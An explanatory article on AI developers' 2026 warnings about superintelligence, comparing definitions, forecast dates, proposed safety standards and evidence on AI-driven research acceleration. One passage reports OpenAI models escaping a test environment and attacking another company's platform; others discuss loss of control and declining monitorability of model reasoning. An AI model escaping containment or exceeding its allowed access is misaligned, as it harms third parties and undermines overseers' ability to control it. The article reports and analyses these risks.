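# AI developers' warnings about superintelligence and their calls for global safety standards before 2028

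## What superintelligence means and what its developers are warning of

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No developer has announced such a system, though several large companies are trying to build one. In 2026, some of those companies' leaders publicly argued that the work was moving too fast for safety research to keep up, and that all developers of the most capable models ("frontier developers") should follow shared safety standards.

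Most of the warnings come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At OpenAI, Sam Altman is chief executive, Greg Brockman is president and Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, has briefly backed the warnings. The news digest Briefly mainly presents Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as someone who sees superintelligent AI as the ultimate tool for scientific discovery. Meta renamed its AI research arm to stress superintelligence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Alexandr Wang in 2025 to lead that work.

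In September 2026, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved the problems of directing and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Days later, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, a policy known as pacing. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI. Musk replied "Dario is right", which commits him to no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and asked for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*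 (2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future.

### Competing definitions

The idea of superintelligence is older than these companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile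 enough to tell them how to control it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978. He wanted there to be only one eventually, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between rival machines.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI roughly as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sets a somewhat higher bar, "generally smarter than humans", so the difference between AGI and superintelligence is a matter of degree. *Governance of superintelligence* said that within ten years, AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive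 work as one of the largest corporations.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, set a broader test. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release for the same campaign sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks".

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" and "superintelligence" carry science-fiction baggage and hype, as Arena Magazine reported. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest definition from any developer. It describes a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems. The system could do anything a person can do remotely, more skillfully than the most capable humans, and work alone for days or weeks as a good employee would. Millions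 of copies would run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and much of its power would come from the number of copies and their speed.

Altman has used a measure based only on quantity. In a speech in India in February 2026, which Dailymotion carries with a transcript, he said that data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. He added that OpenAI could be wrong in this forecast, and he gave no unit for intellectual capacity. Two months later, OpenAI published a policy paper that used another definition. According to The Decoder, the paper defines superintelligence as systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. This threshold rises as the AI tools available to people improve.

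### A system that proves theorems but cannot run an office

AI has improved very unevenly, so it matters in practice which of these definitions is used. By December 2026 AI agents, models that operate a computer and pursue a task on their own, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could manage jobs of about four minutes, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the India speech Altman said that in little more than a year AI had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics. By September Pachocki was saying that models were becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. He added that OpenAI could make its models even better at mathematical research but was prioritising the automation of AI research. AI's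 judgement has lagged behind these skills. Anthropic reported in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still fell well short of them in choosing which goals to pursue.

A system might prove famous theorems but fail at ordinary office work, for example by losing track of a long project or misjudging what a client wants. It would count as superintelligent under some of these definitions but not others.

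| Definition | Is the theorem prover superintelligent? |
|---|---|
| Good: beats anyone at every intellectual activity | No, since office work is an intellectual activity |
| OpenAI, 2023: above experts in most domains, with a large corporation's output | Perhaps on the first count, very unlikely on the second |
| Future of Life Institute, statement: essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Future of Life Institute, press release: most cognitive tasks | Depends on how one counts tasks |
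| Amodei: proves theorems and does all remote work better than the best humans | No |
| Altman: more intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Possibly, if enough copies run and proofs weigh heavily |
| OpenAI, 2026: beats the smartest humans who have AI help | Yes in mathematics; the wording fixes no range of tasks |

Two people can agree on everything a machine can do in 2028 and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived, if they define superintelligence differently. Any forecast of when it will arrive needs to state the definition it uses.

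Pachocki wrote that AI could become very useful or very dangerous without matching or exceeding all human abilities, as long as it surpassed "enough of them". A theorem prover that was also superb at breaking into computer networks could do enormous damage even if it were hopeless at office work. Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. The case for safety standards is therefore stronger when it is based on particular abilities than on whether a system counts as superintelligent.

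### Self-improvement, alignment and loss of control

Recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's explosion, is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Developers use the phrase in a strict sense and a loose one. In June 2026 Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". By September Amodei was writing that it had begun across the industry, meaning that AI was doing a growing part of the work of building the next generation. Both statements can be true. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were by then handling much of the company's technical troubleshooting, while people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

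Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether the system tries to do the task in front of it, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but they have no satisfactory theory of how that behaviour carries over to situations outside that training. Instead, they rely heavily on monitoring the system, above all by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a system is doing and why, has been getting worse. One reason Brockman has given, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, is that advanced models may do more of their computation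 without writing it down.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The familiar concern is that a misaligned system could resist correction. Altman and Brockman add that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Better alignment would not remove this second risk, which is why they also ask for limits on capability. People could also lose control more slowly, as companies under competitive pressure hand over one decision after another to AI. According to Business Today, Altman has said that he and Brockman strongly disagree with the idea of such a gradual handover.

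Misuse is a separate danger, in which the AI follows the instructions of someone who means harm. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the main cases. The two dangers may overlap. Pachocki expects that a maliciously trained agent could go beyond what its operator intended.

### Standards, commitments, laws and treaties

"Global safety standards" can refer to four different things. A technical standard is an agreed way of measuring something, often with a pass mark. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, for instance, proposes common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. Such a standard binds nobody until someone adopts it. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to follow a rule, and the company can usually withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, has promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

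A law binds every company in a government's jurisdiction, whether or not the company agrees. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points to statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which Anthropic supported as a way to make developers disclose their safety procedures. He now also wants binding tests modeled on aviation safety. A treaty binds only the states that join it. In the 2023 post, Altman compared what the world may need to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. He repeated the comparison in India, where he also called safeguards urgent, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

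The same rule can take each of these forms in turn. For example, a rule might bar developers from training a model above a certain capability unless people can monitor it. The test for whether people can monitor the model is a technical standard. OpenAI could promise to apply the test, Congress could make it compulsory in the United States, and a treaty could oblige other governments to do the same. OpenAI envisaged roughly this order in 2023, with companies acting first, then individual countries, and eventually an international authority. Amodei's plan also starts with one company's commitment, then moves to coordination among democracies and later with authoritarian governments, though he says the steps may overlap.

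The 30 November proposal is still at the earliest stage. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

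### The developers' argument

Put in order, the developers' case has four premises, and the sections that follow test each of them.

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. It could escape human control, or people could use it to do great harm.
3. No company can hold back safely on its own, because less cautious rivals would overtake it.
4. Developers and governments can agree on workable standards in time.

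The first premise covers claims about different things. Altman's 2028 date refers to the balance of intellectual capacity, while Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if the established trend of more computing power yielding more capable models lasts "only a year or two longer". Some outside researchers reject both claims. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that current systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Amodei concedes that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines.

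Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the developers' conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have signed its call for one. The developers want to keep building under limits, a position that also depends on the third and fourth premises.

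OpenAI's conduct bears on the third premise. In September 2026 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for anyone else, and Altman and Brockman report that this had "a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop alone for a while, but the premise requires that it could not do so for long enough to matter. Altman and Brockman's evidence for this is mainly that they cannot see whether other laboratories are taking comparable care.

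The fourth premise has the least support so far. Amodei expects that some coordination among companies would need government backing to be legal, and that compliance by authoritarian states would be hard to verify. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Their objection applies at least in part to the limits that Altman and Brockman now propose, because enforcing a worldwide cap on capability would also require detecting any developer who exceeded it in secret.

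## The dates developers have given for superintelligence

Developers have given dates for research milestones, AGI and superintelligence. A research milestone is a specific task, such as completing a few days of research under human direction, and a model can reach one while falling well short of AGI. Amodei's "powerful AI" is close to superintelligence, because it would outdo the most capable people at all remote work, but writers have classed it as both AGI and superintelligence. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* noted that some might call it AGI, while Lockwood, whose website lists AI predictions by year, writes that Amodei expects superintelligence "as early as 2026".

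### From ten years to a couple of years

OpenAI's early dates were approximate. In May 2023 the company called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, or by May 2033. In *The Intelligence Age*, posted on his personal blog on 23 September, Altman (2024) said it was possible that superintelligence would exist "in a few thousand days". Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which he said that it might take longer but that he was "confident we'll get there".

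If "a few thousand" days means 2,000 to 3,000, counting from 23 September 2024 gives a range from 16 March 2030 to 10 December 2032.

In a speech in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said OpenAI believed it might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). A couple of years from then is February 2028, about 1,240 days after the blog post. In 17 months, Altman's estimate had become earlier by at least two years and perhaps by nearly five. Some of that shift may come from a lower target, since "early versions" of superintelligence could be weaker than what he had in mind in 2024. He also said that a superintelligence would run a major company better than any executive "at some point on its development curve", but he did not promise that for the early versions.

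### Two claims in one speech

Altman made his forecast about data centres, which he dated to the end of 2028, in the next sentence of the New Delhi speech. He began it with "If we are right", so the forecast was conditional on early superintelligence being a couple of years away. He used the year 2028 only in the forecast about data centres.

The claim about early superintelligence and the claim about data centres could each come true without the other. The first is about how capable an AI system is, while the second is about a total that depends on how many copies of a system are running and how fast they work. For example, data centres might run billions of copies of a model that no expert would call superintelligent.

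The opposite case is also possible, as figures from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* show. He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. That is equivalent to 500 million minds working at human speed, or about 6% of a world population of just over 8 billion. At 100 times human speed, the top of the range in his definition of powerful AI, the total would be 5 billion. For most of the world's intellectual capacity to be inside data centres, each genius would have to count for more than one ordinary person at the higher speed and more than 16 at the lower. Without a unit for intellectual capacity, nobody could say in December 2028 whether Altman's forecast had come true.

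News reports combined the two claims. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* quoted both sentences but left out "If we are right". *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) attached the year to the wrong claim, and CIOL described the speech as a two-year timeline for AGI, although Altman did not mention AGI. The combined version gets the date of early superintelligence roughly right, because a couple of years from February 2026 is early 2028, but it drops the condition and makes a vague estimate look like a forecast for a specific year.

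### Amodei's moving window

Amodei gave his first date in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that there are also ways it could take much longer. AI for Less Suffering, a website of extracts from writing on AI, reproduces the sentence.

Five months later, Anthropic repeated the forecast with three different degrees of confidence. In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The submission's introduction gave a later date more firmly, saying that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a summary on its website, Anthropic said "we expect" powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", citing Amodei's essay, in which he had said only that 2026 was the earliest it might happen.

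Anthropic's submission also described a slightly less capable system than Amodei's "powerful AI". Amodei's system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, whereas Anthropic's has abilities "matching or exceeding" those of prizewinners. Anthropic kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" but left the millions of fast copies out of its list of required properties.

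In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. In the same essay he saw "a decent chance" that it would arrive in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. If AI keeps improving exponentially, he wrote, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before it beats humans at essentially everything. He also thought that in one to two years, one generation of AI might be able to build the next on its own. In June he called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws, the pattern by which more computing power yields predictably better models, hold for another year or two.

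Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has moved from 2026 to the middle of 2027, and each time it was between one and two years away. Altman's dates moved closer over roughly the same period. Amodei's wording has become more confident even as his date has slipped. In 2024 he said only that powerful AI "could" arrive that soon, but by June 2026 he was calling it likely under a stated condition.

### Research goals and AGI

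OpenAI's most exact dates are for automating AI research. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information credited the dates to Pachocki, who was also on the livestream, and called them a "very specific prediction".

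These dates are better understood as goals than as forecasts. A company can move people and computing power towards a target it has set, which makes success more likely than with an ordinary forecast, but it can also choose to miss it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports strong progress towards the March 2028 goal but adds that the company will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough.

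The automated researcher would work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, so building one would not be the same as building superintelligence. The two are easy to confuse because the date given for the researcher, March 2028, is a month after the end of Altman's "couple of years". Developers expect automated research to bring superintelligence closer, but that is a separate claim with its own evidence.

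OpenAI also forecast what AI would discover. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) made a more modest forecast for 2026, that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries". The company was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", a forecast that is very hard to prove wrong because it has no end date.

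Altman has dated AGI less often. In 2025 he called it "not a super-useful term", Lockwood notes. In 2026 he told an interviewer that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Together with the New Delhi speech, this implies a gap of about 14 months between AGI and early superintelligence.

### "Arriving" and "has arrived"

Other company leaders have said that superintelligence is coming without giving a date. When Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, he told staff in a memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight", according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*. Wang, who runs that laboratory, posted "Superintelligence is arriving" on 22 November 2026, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He added that how humanity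 acts "over the next year", or until November 2027, would have great consequences.

Wang was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He reasoned that a model able to help with such a problem no longer lacks raw intelligence. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him describing the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He thought AI would probably close these gaps and vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field.

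Musk went further the same day, writing that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. If Wang is right about the remaining gaps, Musk is wrong under most definitions of superintelligence, because a model with those gaps is closer to the theorem prover that cannot run an office.

Musk had already said in July that "We are in the Singularity", and Altman said something similar on a podcast that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the term, meant an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. Altman uses it for a gradual change. He wrote in a June 2025 essay that the takeoff had already started and that "the singularity happens bit by bit", so his July 2026 statement does not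 mark a new event.

Both men spoke shortly after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company's platform. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was not the singularity, which in his view would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

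### The record in order

| Who and when | Wording | What would arrive | Date implied | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | "within the next ten years" | AI above expert skill in most domains | By May 2033 | "conceivable" |
| Altman, September 2024 | "in a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | March 2030 to December 2032 | "possible" |
| Amodei, October 2024, in AI for Less Suffering | "as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "could" |
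| Anthropic, March 2025, submission | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI | Late 2026 at the earliest | "could" |
| Anthropic, March 2025, website | "late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI | By early 2027 | "we expect" |
| Altman, June 2025 | "figure out novel insights" | Research milestone | 2026 | "will likely" |
| Zuckerberg, June 2025, in Quartz | "coming into sight" | Superintelligence | None | No odds given |
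| OpenAI, October 2025, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | "automated AI research intern" | Research milestone | September 2026 | Company goal |
| OpenAI, October 2025, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | "true automated AI researcher" | Research milestone | March 2028 | Company goal |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "very small discoveries" | Research milestone | 2026 | "we expect" |
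| OpenAI, November 2025 | "more significant discoveries" | Research milestone | 2028 or later | "pretty confident" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | January 2027 to January 2028 at the earliest | "could"; "a decent chance" |
| Altman, February 2026, in Digital Watch | "only a couple of years away" | Early superintelligence | About February 2028 | "may" |
| Altman, February 2026, in Digital Watch | "by the end of 2028" | Most intellectual capacity inside data centres | End of 2028 | "could", if early superintelligence is on schedule |
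| Amodei, June 2026 | "only a year or two longer" | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "likely", if scaling laws hold |
| Altman, 2026, in Lockwood | By the end of the year | AGI, inside OpenAI | December 2026 | Stated without odds |
| Wang, November 2026, in Anews | "Superintelligence is arriving" | Superintelligence | None | Flat assertion |
| Musk, November 2026, in Mint | "has arrived" | Superintelligence | Already here | Flat assertion |

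Three of these statements mention 2028, in reference to an automated researcher, significant discoveries and the contents of data centres. None of the 18 statements sets a date by which safety standards must exist. Wang's "next year" is the closest to a deadline, but it covers everything humanity might do about AI. A 2028 deadline for standards is an inference from the possibility that early superintelligence will arrive around then, since the rules would need to be in place first.

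### Doubts about current architectures

The day before Altman's speech in New Delhi, Hassabis and the AI researcher Yann LeCun questioned at the same summit whether current architectures, the basic designs of AI models, can reach AGI at all, according to Hindustan Times. If they are right, extra computing power will not produce AGI until someone invents a better design, and no one can predict when that will happen. The newspaper called Altman's timeline the most aggressive of any speaker at the three-day event.

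Altman's dates rest on the opposite view. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that the insights behind models such as GPT-4 "will take us very far" and that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for a different architecture, but his forecast of one to two years leaves little time to find one.

When journalists asked Altman about the doubts, he replied that OpenAI was "converting even some of the biggest sceptics", though "maybe not some of the ones from today". As evidence, he cited an OpenAI model's solutions to seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems without published proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later strengthened his case, and it is now hard to argue that current methods cannot contribute original ideas of the highest order. However, Hassabis and LeCun were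 asking about general ability, which no single proof can settle.

Wang raised a different objection to fixed dates. In a follow-up post of 23 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He noted that Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory, including Meta's own, to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. If the laboratories did so, the dates in the table would presumably be later. Altman's forecast, which began "on our current trajectory", assumes no such change.

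### Predictions that have come due

OpenAI met its first research goal on time. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This is compatible with the goal, since interns work under direction, but much remains to be done before March 2028.

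The same announcement reported that agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The forecasts about discovery also came true, and OpenAI's was too cautious. The "novel insights" Altman forecast had arrived by February 2026, when he could point to First Proof and new results in theoretical physics. OpenAI had expected only very small discoveries that year, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Raj reports that Wang described proving it as potentially the greatest intellectual accomplishment in human history. OpenAI had forecast results of this kind for "2028 and beyond", at least a year later. In November 2025, OpenAI also expected that AI would "soon"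 manage tasks lasting days or weeks, which has come true for tasks lasting days.

Amodei's dates for powerful AI have been less accurate. Less than a month of 2026 remains, and powerful AI has not arrived. In his June essay he still placed it in the future, and Anthropic reported the same month that Claude fell well short of skilled people at choosing which goals to pursue. Amodei's 2024 forecast cannot strictly be wrong, because he said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Anthropic's website made a firmer forecast by writing "we expect", with a deadline of early 2027. That forecast will probably fail, since within a few months a system would have to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and handle complex tasks on its own for as long as weeks. The looser claim in the submission, that powerful AI will exist before the administration leaves office, has two more years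 to come true.

OpenAI's success with its research milestones is only weak evidence for the dates developers have given for superintelligence. A company forecasting its own research a year ahead can see models that outsiders cannot, and it needs progress in only one area. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires it to exceed the best people in most fields and at every remote task, so its arrival depends on whichever ability improves most slowly. In 2026, AI's mathematical ability improved faster than OpenAI had predicted, while its judgement in choosing research goals lagged behind.

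Altman forecast that OpenAI would have AGI internally by 31 December 2026. The forecast would count as correct if OpenAI had a system by then that Altman would call AGI, even if the company had not released anything.

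## Why developers expect AI to speed up its own development

The dates that Altman and Amodei give depend on two expectations. They expect scaling laws to hold, so that models keep improving as companies train them with more computing power, and they expect recursive self-improvement to speed up progress.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how far off its predictions are. As developers train a model with more computing power, or "compute", the loss falls along a smooth curve. The simplest formula for this curve is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers work out from small training runs. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Cutting it by another 11% takes 100 times the original compute, so steady improvement requires exponential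 growth in compute.

This regularity lets a developer estimate how well a very large model will predict text before paying to train it. Perplexity, the score that Altman and Brockman want to use for their limits, is another way to express the same loss. No formula predicts from either number whether a model can prove theorems or manage an office. When Amodei makes his forecast conditional on scaling laws, he is also assuming that useful abilities will keep improving as the loss falls.

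Pachocki considers compute the main driver of progress. He writes that OpenAI came to take this seriously around 2017, after seeing consistent gains from scaling in several projects, including robotics and an early language model, and then sought much more compute than it had planned. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries along the way, because significant algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. He acknowledges that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

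### From writing code to training a successor

To build a better model, researchers write code, run experiments, decide which ideas are worth testing and train the new system. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of this work their models can do.

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would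 have taken a person four years.

Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's research has shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

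Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These results show that Claude has become far better than people at this kind of task, where someone else sets the goal and the measure of success. They do not mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster, because theAI's speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

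OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' everyday work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

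Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose its own experiments. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

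In a second test, on smaller decisions, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

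No developer has announced an AI system that trained its own successor from start to finish. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a system doing so by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Pachocki writes that OpenAI's internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. In November, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

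### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 for the faster part and 20 for the rest, making it about 3.6 times faster overall. If AI did the 80% a hundred times faster, the project would be only 4.8 times faster, and the overall speedup could never exceed 5 however fast that part became. If AI instead helped with 95% of the work at the original tenfold speed, the project would be 6.9 times faster.

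Anthropic has already run into this limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Claude was producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic now also has Claude review every change. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

In July METR (2026) published a note by Thomas Kwa on what an eightfold rise in code implies about the speed of research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding would only let them spend twice as much time on the other work. That would double the number of projects and the amount of code, so an eightfold rise means that the proportions have changed. Either AI has made coding at least 23 times faster, on Kwa's assumptions, and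 the extra code is worth little, or the speed-up is smaller and the extra code is worth a lot. The total amount of code is consistent with either explanation. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### When self-improvement would keep accelerating

Amdahl's law gives the size of a single speed-up. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner.

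Software efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. If it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, which can raise efficiency again. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Researchers usually write r for the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The feedback loop accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

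The table shows why developers expect AI to speed up its own development. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Value of r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
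| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If r is 0.5, AI keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly. If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an unlimited number would fit into 41 months. That is physically impossible, so r would eventually have to fall as researchers used up the easier improvements.

Progress can also speed up for a while when r is below 1. This happens if companies keep adding chips, or while AI is still taking over tasks from people, since each task it takes over brings a one-time gain. A measured speed-up does not by itself show that r is above 1. To estimate r, researchers need to know how much effort went into each gain in efficiency, but lines of code and hours of agent time are poor measures of effort.

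### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The most detailed outside check on this claim is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which took no payment from Anthropic. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including results from unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

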